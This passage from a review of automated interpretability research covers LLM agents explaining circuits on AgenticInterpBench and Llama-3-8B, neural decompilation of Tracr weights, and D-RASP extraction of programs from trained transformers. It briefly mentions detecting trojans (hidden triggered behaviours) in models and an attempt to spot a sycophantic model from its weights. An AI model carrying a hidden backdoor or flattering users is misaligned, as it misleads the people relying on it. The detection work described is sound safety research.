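An agent can go wrong at any stage, so Khan and colleagues rated the stages separately on a sample of 17 components. They scored from 0 to 2 whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, and whether each plan would really test the hypothesis. The last column repeats the share of successful code runs on the full benchmark:

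| Model | Hypothesis follows from observation | Plan tests the hypothesis | Successful code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The observations fully supported 16 of the 17 hypotheses from each commercial model, but only seven of Qwen's. Qwen tended to begin with a valid but general observation and then add details without evidence, such as roles for particular neurons. These counts don't measure accuracy, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be false.

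In one bad run, the agent studied a network that multiplies every number in a list by the list's length, so that 2, 4, 6 becomes 6, 12, 18. The first MLP layer computes the length from information gathered by an attention head. The agent observed that the layer was highly active and different neurons were strongest at different positions. It then hypothesized that the layer applies a nonlinear transformation to each token, which does not follow from those observations. To test this, it planned to replace the three most active neurons with their averages and check whether neuron 84 had any effect. Neither result would have supported or refuted the hypothesis.

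Other plans tested only part of a claim. An agent studying the network that detects spam words hypothesized that the first MLP layer recognizes spam patterns by combining features from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the layer at the positions of spam words and to ablate one neuron. These tests might have shown that the layer matters for detecting spam, but not that it uses earlier tokens. According to the answer key, the layer only checks whether each token is one of the spam words.

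GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, although its plans were weaker. Ranking the three commercial models by their plans gives the reverse of ranking them by their code. This may be partly because more thorough experiments need more complicated code, but three models are too few to tell.

Most of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes. Agents used arrays of the wrong shape, called library functions incorrectly, or failed to account for the extra token at the beginning of the input, which shifts every position by one. Some stored their results under the wrong name, so HyVE could not read them. The agent has five attempts at each stage to get its code to work, and each attempt starts without the variables from the one before. After that, it has to draw its conclusion from whatever it has. Khan and colleagues suggest that better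 helper functions would prevent many of these failures. If so, the failures reflect the tools a model was using more than its ability to understand circuits.

This affected the final explanations. Claude settled on a supported hypothesis most reliably and had the best tags. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4 settled on one least often, despite its better plans. Qwen left many components unresolved.

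The ratings of plans are the least certain part of this analysis. The two students' kappa for plans was only 0.46 on the larger sample, and Khan and colleagues did not make plan quality an official score. LLM judges that rated all the plans also scored GPT-5.4 well ahead, at 1.85, but scored Gemini and Claude close together, at 1.13 and 1.00.

An experiment can run correctly and still give a misleading result. When Geng and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with average values, the worse of two circuits got the better standard score in 1% to 22% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. The plan for L1H2 also relied on averages, but replacing one component disturbs a network much less than replacing most of it.

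### How much came from looking inside

The task score depends least on the network's internals. The agent has example inputs and outputs from the start, and in the last stage it is instructed to check its task description against at least two of them and to go with the examples if they conflict with its findings about the components. This is sensible for getting the task right, but it makes a correct description weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit. The agent could have worked out the task from the examples, as agents do with FIND's hidden functions.

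Khan and colleagues tested two reduced versions of HyVE. One skips the observation stage, so the agent has to guess before running causal tests. The other skips validation and accepts the first hypothesis.

| Model | Tasks, full agent | Tasks, no observation | Tasks, no validation | Descriptions, full agent | Descriptions, no observation | Descriptions, no validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
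| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The full agent had the best task score with every model. Some of the differences are too large to be chance, such as the 18 points Claude lost without observation, but others are only a few points, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs. Tag scores mostly followed the same pattern, with losses of at most eight points, though Qwen's was one point higher without validation.

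When the causal tests were removed, every model kept roughly nine tenths or more of its score for component descriptions. Khan and colleagues still don't recommend skipping the tests, because they think an explanation that happens to be correct needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanism. That is a reasonable standard for research, but the benchmark gives a lucky guess the same score as a tested conclusion.

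Neither version shows how an agent would do without any access to the network, because the agent without observation can still intervene and the agent without validation can still record activations. An agent that runs the network during observation can also try new inputs and see the outputs, which gives it more examples to generalize from. Some of the benefit of observation may therefore come from these extra examples rather than from the network's internals. The obvious control would be an agent that sees only the original examples and the names of the components, graded on all 84 circuits.

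Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same information, but the researchers didn't prescribe a method for Claude Code. Both scored 0.77 on tasks. HyVE did better on tags and component descriptions, and 94% of its code ran successfully, compared with 69% for Claude Code.

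Khan and colleagues then read through what Claude Code had done:

| What Claude Code did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Made at least one causal intervention | 15 |
| Only observed the network | 12 |
| Worked from the examples without loading the network | 4 |

It did as well as HyVE on tasks, even though more than half of its runs had no causal evidence. HyVE did better on individual components, which suggests that its stricter procedure helps there, but it is hard to say how much from a single comparison on a subset of 55 components.

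A more decisive control would change the mechanism and keep the behavior. Ahmed (2026) did something similar with image classifiers in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small trained networks as text, without any tools, and asked what the networks had learned. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Claude named the dataset and correctly separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs.

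Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs, so the classes no longer had their usual numbers but the network otherwise worked as before. Opus 5.5 still found the two groups, but it named the classes by their usual order and got every pair it interpreted wrong. It had found some real structure in the weights but supplied the meanings from memory. Most of these results come from single runs, and Opus 5.5 could not run experiments as HyVE can.

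For circuits, the equivalent would be a pair of networks that give the same outputs by different methods. For example, one could compute frac_prevs by averaging marks and the other by dividing a running count. An agent that relied on the examples would explain both networks the same way. Researchers could start with Sun and Toneva's hard-coded transformers, four that sort and two that count, because each group does the same task in different ways.

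### Small circuits, already located

The average circuit in AgenticInterpBench has 1.94 components, and the largest has ten. Some have only one, like many of the TracrBench networks, which apply a single function to each number. If such a network turns 8 and 27 into 2 and 3, an agent can report that its MLP layer computes cube roots, tag it as a MAPPER and get a full score from these input-output examples alone. Average scores therefore don't show how well agents do when several components depend on each other, but scores broken down by circuit size would.

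HyVE's instructions list the components and state that they are causally relevant to the task, so on these networks it never has to detect a component that does nothing or one that is missing from the list. Khan and colleagues therefore present their results as a measure of circuit explanation only. An agent that also had to locate the components could score lower, because it would sometimes explain the wrong ones.

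Leaving out IOI removes the most obvious risk of memorization, but InterpBench has been public since 2024, so a model may have seen its programs during training. This is less worrying than with IOI, because far fewer people have written about what each component of, say, the spam network does.

### Newer models

The commercial models in these experiments were all available by May 2026. By November, researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of AgenticInterpBench with either, although it would not cost much. Khan and colleagues estimate that the full benchmark cost $34 with Gemini, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude, or less than $2 per circuit.

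The scores would probably rise with newer models, if only because these are likely to make fewer coding mistakes. There is also some evidence that newer models can learn more from a network's weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra received the middle layers of three small language models as raw numbers. It listed exactly the attention heads that measurements had identified as copying heads. The three models were naturally trained, so its answers were checked against measurements rather than a known design. When one of two versions of a larger model was sycophantic, however, Astra failed in all four attempts to identify it from the weights alone. It succeeded with all three pairs when it could also inspect attention patterns.

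In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried grading explanations without a judge. They had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks and four language tasks, with no training. Opus 5.5 then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session tried to rebuild the network from only the description and the task. Ashok and colleagues similarly checked descriptions of Python functions by having a model turn the descriptions back into code.

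One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. At each step, it replaces the pair with their difference and the smaller number, so 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, and then 4 and 0. It needs only three hidden units, which it uses 1,000 times in a row. Someone who knew only that the network finds greatest common divisors could build a much larger network that stores the answers in a table.

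All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were 100% accurate on new examples. This is not very informative, because Opus 5.5 had also reached 100% on these tasks when it wrote the originals without a description. The sizes of the networks are better evidence. On average, the rebuilt networks had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without a description. On the language tasks, where no network was perfect, the rebuilt networks' predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 without a description.

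A test like this automatically penalizes vague explanations and needs no reference note. But two networks of similar size can use different methods, and if the builder is the same model as the describer, it may fill gaps in the description the way the describer would have. The describer also had an easier task than HyVE, which has to infer a component's role from trained weights. Mehta and colleagues store each network as a Python file that sets its weights, so a model with that file can read the design directly.

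## Recovering programs from compiled and trained weights

Readers can interpret a sentence about a component in different ways. A program is a stricter description because anyone can run it and compare its outputs with the network's. Decompilation means recovering a readable program from a network's weights, and researchers have tried it in two main ways. Some train a second neural network to recover the source program from weights that Tracr compiled. Others rewrite a naturally trained transformer as a very long program and then delete the unnecessary lines.

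### Learning to undo the compiler

Tracr follows fixed rules, so a programmer could write rules that turn its weights back into RASP. Baker (2023) points out in *Inverse Tracr* that such rules would work only on networks that Tracr compiled. Baker instead trained a neural network to do the translation, hoping this approach would extend to less orderly weights. A network like this, which takes another network's weights as input, is called a meta-model.

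A meta-model needs a huge number of programs to learn from, and TracrBench has only 121. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated programs at random. Their algorithm starts with a pool of two RASP variables, "tokens" and "indices". It repeatedly picks an operation, takes the inputs from the pool, and adds the result to the pool. Later, it also removes variables once a line has used them, until only one variable remains, the program's output. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly and kept about 533,000, each with 5 to 12 lines.

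The decompiler takes a compiled network as input in the form of 8 to 42 vectors, one for each weight matrix. Each vector contains the flattened matrix and labels for its shape, position and function, with padding to make all the vectors the same length. The decompiler is a transformer modeled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, and generates the program one token at a time. Each line of the program takes four tokens, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

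On 1,000 new programs, 91% of the decompiler's answers compiled, 73% behaved like the original program, and 26% were identical to it. Because the 73% figure measures only behavior, some of those programs may work differently from the network.

Many of the differences are probably harmless. In one case, the original took the absolute value of a variable, while the decompiler wrote "x if x > 0, else 0". The variable was a count and never negative, so the two functions always agreed. Thurnherr and Riesen note that different programs may even compile to the same weights. But programs with the same outputs can also take different steps, like the two for frac_prevs. Compiling the decompiler's answer and comparing its weights with the original weights would help tell these cases apart.

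Matching a program's behavior is also easier than it sounds. Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their randomly generated programs and found that about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program in the dataset. Baker also generated programs at random and found that they often return the same value for every input.

### Longer programs and less orderly weights

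Small errors add up in long programs. If a decompiler gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole program of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per token, it would have an 82% chance of fully recovering one of Thurnherr and Riesen's shortest programs (20 tokens) and a 62% chance for one of their longest (48 tokens).

Baker used programs of up to 15 lines with five tokens each, for which the same formula gives 47%. Baker's meta-model was far less accurate. It got 73% of the tokens right, the same figure as Thurnherr and Riesen's, but this is a much weaker result because only 0.4% of the programs were entirely correct. The meta-model often failed when Tracr had merged several operations into one MLP layer. For example, if a program applied two functions in a row, it might report only one. A missing line also shifts all the lines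 after it, so the scoring counts those as wrong too.

Baker's meta-model predicted all the tokens at once, and Baker expected that generating them one at a time would help. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler generated them one at a time and was exactly right much more often, although its programs were also shorter.

Baker then tried weights that did not come straight from the compiler. One set came from compressing Tracr networks with Lindner and colleagues' method. Another came from training networks from random weights so that each layer reproduced the output of the matching layer in a compiled network.

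| Weights | Networks generated | Tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Tracr | 900,000 | 73% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Tracr, compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained to copy a Tracr network | 71,000 | 60% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Baker calls the last group natural models, but they were not trained in the usual way, because a compiled network guided every layer. It is also hard to say why accuracy fell, because Baker had much less data for the harder cases and the meta-models overfitted. Data was limited because training a network takes minutes, while compiling one takes a fraction of a second. Even the 60% may overstate the meta-models' ability, since some tokens, such as the blanks in unused input slots, are probably easy to predict without interpreting the weights.

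Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler only on compiled weights, and they name the difference between compiled and trained weights as a main obstacle to using it in practice. Another is that the decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would rule out using it on large language models.

They suggest answering narrower questions, such as whether a network contains a backdoor, instead of recovering a whole program. Lauro Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, has worked on both problems with colleagues. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they trained meta-models to generate RASP code from Tracr networks and to detect trojans (hidden behaviors set off by a trigger) in image models.

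### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

Another option is to make the network easier to read. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a modified transformer for this purpose in *Learning Transformer Programs*, and *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another such design, the Discrete Transformer. These networks learn their programs through training, but their designs limit them to mechanisms that are easy to convert into code.

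Huang and colleagues' 2026 RASP decompilation method works on small transformers with the ordinary GPT-2 design, trained only to do their task. It rewrites the network's own calculations, so it does not need a meta-model or examples of correct programs.

The rewriting relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the start, the stream at position i is a vector tᵢ for the token plus a vector pᵢ for the position. An attention head in the first layer scores each pair of positions using a matrix M, and this score splits into four terms:

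(tᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢᵀMtⱼ + tᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMtⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

The first term is a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. The other terms are similar tables for the remaining combinations of tokens and positions. Each term becomes one "select" line in a program, and the same expansion continues through the later layers. The resulting program is in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which selectors can hold graded scores instead of just marking pairs of positions.

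Layer norm, which Tracr leaves out, complicates decompilation because it divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the whole stream, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace this number with a learned constant. If this changes the network's behavior too much, decompilation fails.

The full program is usually far too long to read. A network with one layer and four heads takes 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads takes 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection and training the gates to minimize

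(difference from the original outputs) + λ × (number of connections kept)

Closing a gate replaces whatever passes through the connection with a learned constant, which is a form of ablation. If the outputs hardly change, the connection can be left out of the program. Higher values of λ give shorter programs. The method prunes connections between whole components before finer details, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Huang and colleagues had trained both of the networks above to find the most frequent token in a string, and both shrank to the same three-step program, which measures how often each token occurs, uses these frequencies as scores, and outputs the token with the highest score.

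In the last stage, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple named operations, such as "attend to the previous position". This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the tables that produce output scores and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest by reading their numbers or looking at sample inputs and outputs.

### A recovered program for nested brackets

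One of the networks learned a language of nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. No more than four brackets may be open at once. After each symbol, the network has to report which symbols could come next and whether the string could end there. Its recovered program has four lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
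prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has an empty selector, so it attends equally to every position so far. The variable a1 therefore holds the fraction of tokens that are a, the fraction that are b, and the fraction that are the special start token. The second line is an MLP, which turns these fractions into a score for each possible next symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth allows every symbol with a positive score.

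Huang and colleagues worked out what the MLP does by examining its outputs for sample inputs. It allows "a" if the a's outnumber the b's by less than four times the number of start tokens. It allows "b" if there are more a's than b's, and it allows the string to end if the two are equal:

| String so far | Fractions of start, a, b | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | a, end |
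| a a b | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| a a a a | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | b |
| a a b b | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | a, end |

Attention computes averages instead of counts, and the start token lets the network recover the counts. There is always exactly one start token, so its fraction shows how much a single token contributes to the average. In the third row, the fraction for `a` is four times the fraction for the start token, so there are four open brackets. Tracr uses its own extra token in much the same way when it compiles `selector_width`, but this network learned the method through training.

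To check a program, Huang and colleagues run it and the original network on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the network must produce an output. For the bracket language, they must agree about every possible next symbol at every step. The researchers keep the shortest program that matches on at least 90% of inputs.

This is better evidence about the mechanism than the 73% for Tracr networks, because the program consists of pieces of the network, with constants replacing the rest. But the researchers also trained those constants, and refitted some MLPs, to preserve the outputs. The program they checked also still had an MLP in its second line, so the check does not directly test the rules that people inferred from that MLP. Replacing the MLP with the written rules and measuring the match again would test them.

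### Which networks contained short programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. The training inputs had at most 50 tokens. A network counted as generalizing to longer inputs if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The researchers kept the network that generalized best on each task.

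The best network generalized on eight of the algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The method recovered a short program for all eight of those tasks and nine of those languages. It failed on all six tasks where no network generalized, including binary addition and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s.

Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. The new results support this, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A network that fails beyond 50 tokens may give erratic answers there, which a short program would have trouble matching. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones, and tried again to decompile them using only short inputs. They succeeded with three but not the other three, so erratic answers on long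 inputs do not explain every failure.

The researchers also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
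| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three majorities, interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The method succeeded on 56 of the 80 networks. Success was strongly linked to generalization, but there were exceptions. Two networks for the interleaved majorities task yielded programs without generalizing, and at least three networks for copying strings without repeated pairs generalized but could not be decompiled.

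The nine decompiled networks for copying in reverse differed only in their random seeds but yielded four different programs, so an agent could not infer a network's program from the task alone.

A network may implement a program even if decompilation fails to recover it. Layer norm was the obstacle in the five formal languages where a network generalized but decompilation failed. One of the five was the bracket language with maximum depth three, although the method worked for depths two, four and 12. The network for depth three may use a similar procedure in a form that D-RASP cannot express, or it may do something else.

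### How far the small tasks limit the finding

Some small transformers learn short programs built from the same kinds of operations that a compiler uses, even when their training doesn't require it. This makes compiled networks less artificial as test cases than their weights suggest. But a trained network may not learn the program a person would write. Tracr's sorting example counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. The trained sorting network that Huang and colleagues describe instead outputs one number at a time, each the smallest number larger than the last, so an answer key based on the Tracr program would be wrong for it.

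The tasks suited the method. Each network learned a single task with an exact answer, and theorists already expected many of these tasks to have short programs. The researchers also chose networks that generalized well. The success rate could be much lower for ordinary networks on less tidy tasks.

Counting lines also makes the programs look simpler than they are, because a line can contain a large table. The sorting task has about 150 tokens, so a table of every pair has around 22,500 entries. People can still see a pattern in a table of that size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which is typical of a language model, the same table would have 2.5 billion entries.

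Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, since its training data covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. The best evidence for this is the program they recovered from the network that copies strings without repeated tokens. It has the same two steps as the circuit that completes repeated text in small language models. However, researchers found that circuit by studying attention heads, and Huang and colleagues have not yet tried to extract such a program from a language model.

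## How agents do on naturally trained networks

Language models such as GPT-2 have no known source program to check an agent's explanation against, so researchers need a substitute. The most obvious is an explanation that human experts have already published.

### Matching the experts

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues reported how their agent did on six circuits from earlier papers. Each paper had sorted the circuit's components into groups and described what each group does:

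| Task | What the network has to do | Network | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | Give the last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
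| Colored objects | Give the color of one of several objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

For each component, the agent starts with 20 example prompts, plus attention patterns and logit-lens results for 10 of them. It then runs its own experiments and writes a description. Once the agent has described every component, Claude Opus 4.1 sorts the components into groups using only these descriptions and the evidence for them.

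GPT-5 judges each description by picking the published group description that fits it best. One score is the share of components for which GPT-5 picks the right group, and another applies the same test to the agent's descriptions of its own groups. The last score, which doesn't use a judge, is computed by pairing each of the agent's groups with one of the experts' groups so that they overlap as much as possible, then counting the components that belong to both groups in a pair.

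The researchers compared the agent with a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls across three analyses of each circuit but did only about as well as the one-shot version. Both came fairly close to the experts' accounts but usually did not match them completely.

The judging is lenient because GPT-5 chooses from only two to seven options. In the greater-than circuit, one group contains all the heads and the other all the MLP layers. A description therefore only needs to suggest that a component looks up the starting year or that it raises the scores of later years. In the entity tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a judge that always picked that group would be right more than 60% of the time.

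Lenient judging may also explain the tie. In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, which the experts call a "name mover" because it copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent saw that the head put 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention on the recipient in the first three prompts. It then wrote new prompts that changed the verbs, reordered the names and added a third person, and concluded that the head promotes the person who is not acting and does not work for companies or other nonhuman characters.

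The one-shot version described the same head as copying the name of the person who isn't acting, which fits the published label equally well. The agent's claim about companies would add something if it is true, but none of the three scores depends on it. Haklay and colleagues see this kind of testing as the agent's main advantage, but the extra experiments may seldom have changed the agent's conclusions. HyVE kept most of its score for component descriptions when Khan and colleagues removed its causal tests.

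### When the expert label is doubtful

Some of the agent's disagreements with the experts turned out to be reasonable. One was over the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, whose label fitted only 42% of passages. A larger one was over 40 heads in the entity tracking circuit, which the experts labeled "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the prompt.

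Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 heads on 500 examples. They measured how often each head gave the right object the most attention, and how often the logit lens showed the head promoting a wrong object from the prompt above all other words. These four heads show the range:

| Head | Most attention on the right object | Wrong object promoted most |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% |
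| 24.5 | 17% | 66% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% |

Only 12 of the 40 heads gave the right object the most attention in more than half of the examples. In a third test, replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt rarely made the right answer more likely, which suggests that few heads reduce its probability. The label may summarize the group fairly but describe some heads badly. A grader who relied on the label would mark an accurate description of head 14.13 as wrong.

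### Memory or reasoning

Another weakness of published answers is that the agent may have memorized them. Claude Opus 4.1 put at least 16 of the 18 heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small into the right groups without any tools. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

Claude's knowledge of the published answer was hard to detect from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different terms from the paper, and still made mistakes. One of the few clues was a one-shot description that called head 9.9 a "name mover", the paper's term.

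An agent can also guess how a circuit works. Claude said it did not know the entity tracking circuit, but it still proposed steps much like the published ones. It suggested that early heads link each object to its box, and that later heads find the box in question and copy its object to the end. Someone who understood transformers could work out this much from the task alone.

To find out whether Claude was using its experimental results on IOI, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them by mixing each result with a shuffled copy of itself:

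noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The results are intact at α = 0 and completely scrambled at α = 1. The scores of both versions barely changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at every level, so Claude was relying on the results to some extent.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the recipient, and shuffling moves that 0.8 to a random word. At α = 0.7, the recipient keeps 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while the random word gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The random word looks more important in a single prompt. But over ten prompts, the larger share goes to different kinds of words while the recipient gets at least 0.24 every time, so a careful agent could find this pattern without knowing the circuit.

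Claude could also have filled the gaps from memory, or recalled the published answer from only a faint signal. The noise test cannot distinguish these possibilities, but repeating it on a circuit not described in any model's training data would help. If scores began to fall at a lower noise level there than on IOI, memory probably helped on IOI.

### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorization by choosing a recent circuit. It is part of Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model, and completes sums such as "12+30+7=". Mamidanna and colleagues published it in 2025, after the stated training cutoffs of the three commercial models that Khan and colleagues tested. The original paper did not say what each component does, so Khan and colleagues worked out reference roles for ten components themselves. They used 99 sums that the model gets right:

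| Component | Reference role | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Head L16H21 | Brings the first number to the last token | 19% |
| Head L15H13 | Brings the second number | 37% |
| Head L15H3 | Brings the third number | 75% |
| Head L15H31 | Backup for the third number | 98% alone, 41% without L15H3 |
| Head L16H1 | Second backup for the third number | No drop alone, 12% without L15H3 and L15H31 |
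| MLP layer 20 | Builds features for the arithmetic | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | Points toward the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| MLP layer 31 | Points toward the answer but is redundant | 99% |
| Head L26H3 | Points toward the answer but is redundant | 100% |
| Head L28H18 | Points toward the answer but is redundant | 100% |

Khan and colleagues deliberately included the last four components. The logit lens suggests that each one helps produce the answer, but the model adds almost as well without it, so an agent that relied on the logit lens would overestimate how much these components matter.

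The two backup heads are difficult for a different reason. Removing either one alone has little or no effect. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first guessed that L16H1 was the main route for the third number. When removing the head made no difference, HyVE rejected that guess and proposed that L16H1 was a backup. It then removed the head together with L15H3 and L15H31, and accuracy dropped further, as expected under the new hypothesis.

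Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With half marks for partly correct descriptions, Gemini scores 0.20 on the addition circuit and Claude scores 0.90. Gemini's low score is surprising because it did best on the synthetic circuits in AgenticInterpBench, describing the most tasks correctly and matching Claude on components.

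Khan and colleagues found that Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal or a head's attention pattern as proof that a component was causing the answer. This habit does little harm on AgenticInterpBench, where the agent can assume that every listed component matters. The habit does not explain all of Gemini's errors. Gemini got seven descriptions wrong and only four components were redundant decoys, so at least three of the errors concerned the other six components.

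Even if the ten components were a random sample, eight correct out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, and the difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be luck. The gap between Claude and Gemini is harder to attribute to luck, but the ten results are not independent, because an agent that misreads the logit lens on one component will probably misread it on the next. The comparison is a reason not to assume that the best model on synthetic circuits will also be the best on trained ones, but it is weak evidence of how often any of these models would be right on other circuits.

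The reference roles are also less certain than those in AgenticInterpBench. Khan and colleagues derived them with ablation, patching and the logit lens, which are much the same tools the agent has. Agreement therefore shows that the agent interprets these experiments as the researchers do. The researchers found that MLP layer 20 matters but does not directly write the answer or the sum of any two numbers. Its reference role is vague as a result, so an equally vague description could get full marks.

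### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no reference explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping parts of their weights should hardly change the network's predictions. An agent that understands a circuit should put such heads in the same group.

For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes. Each time, they measured how far the network's next-token probabilities moved, using 40 prompts. The average of the two changes is the distance between the heads. They then scored every grouping with the silhouette, a standard measure of how well separated groups are:

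silhouette of a head = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a head is 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other one, its silhouette is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The highest possible value is 1, and a negative value means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages over all heads:

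| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are clearly better than random ones, but on most circuits they are worse than the experts'. The agent again has no consistent lead over the one-shot version. On four of the five circuits, but not on Pythia-160M, groupings with a higher silhouette tended to agree more with the experts', so the measure seems to capture something about function.

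Even the experts' groups score low, and for colored objects they score almost zero. The groups may be wrong, but the measure also has problems. Two heads that hardly affect the output will appear similar, because swapping their weights changes little. Heads in different layers may appear different even when they do the same job, if they read information stored in different formats. The silhouette score also doesn't depend on the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and be wrong about what every group does. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. Its most practical use may be choosing among several runs of the same agent, since the results varied a lot between runs.

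### Describing features

Other agents describe features instead of circuit components. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. There are too many features for experts to label, so researchers usually score a description by how well it predicts when the feature is active.

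Delphi, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, generates descriptions of features much as OpenAI did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model then uses each description to predict which passages activate the feature (the detection score) and whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it (the fuzzing score).

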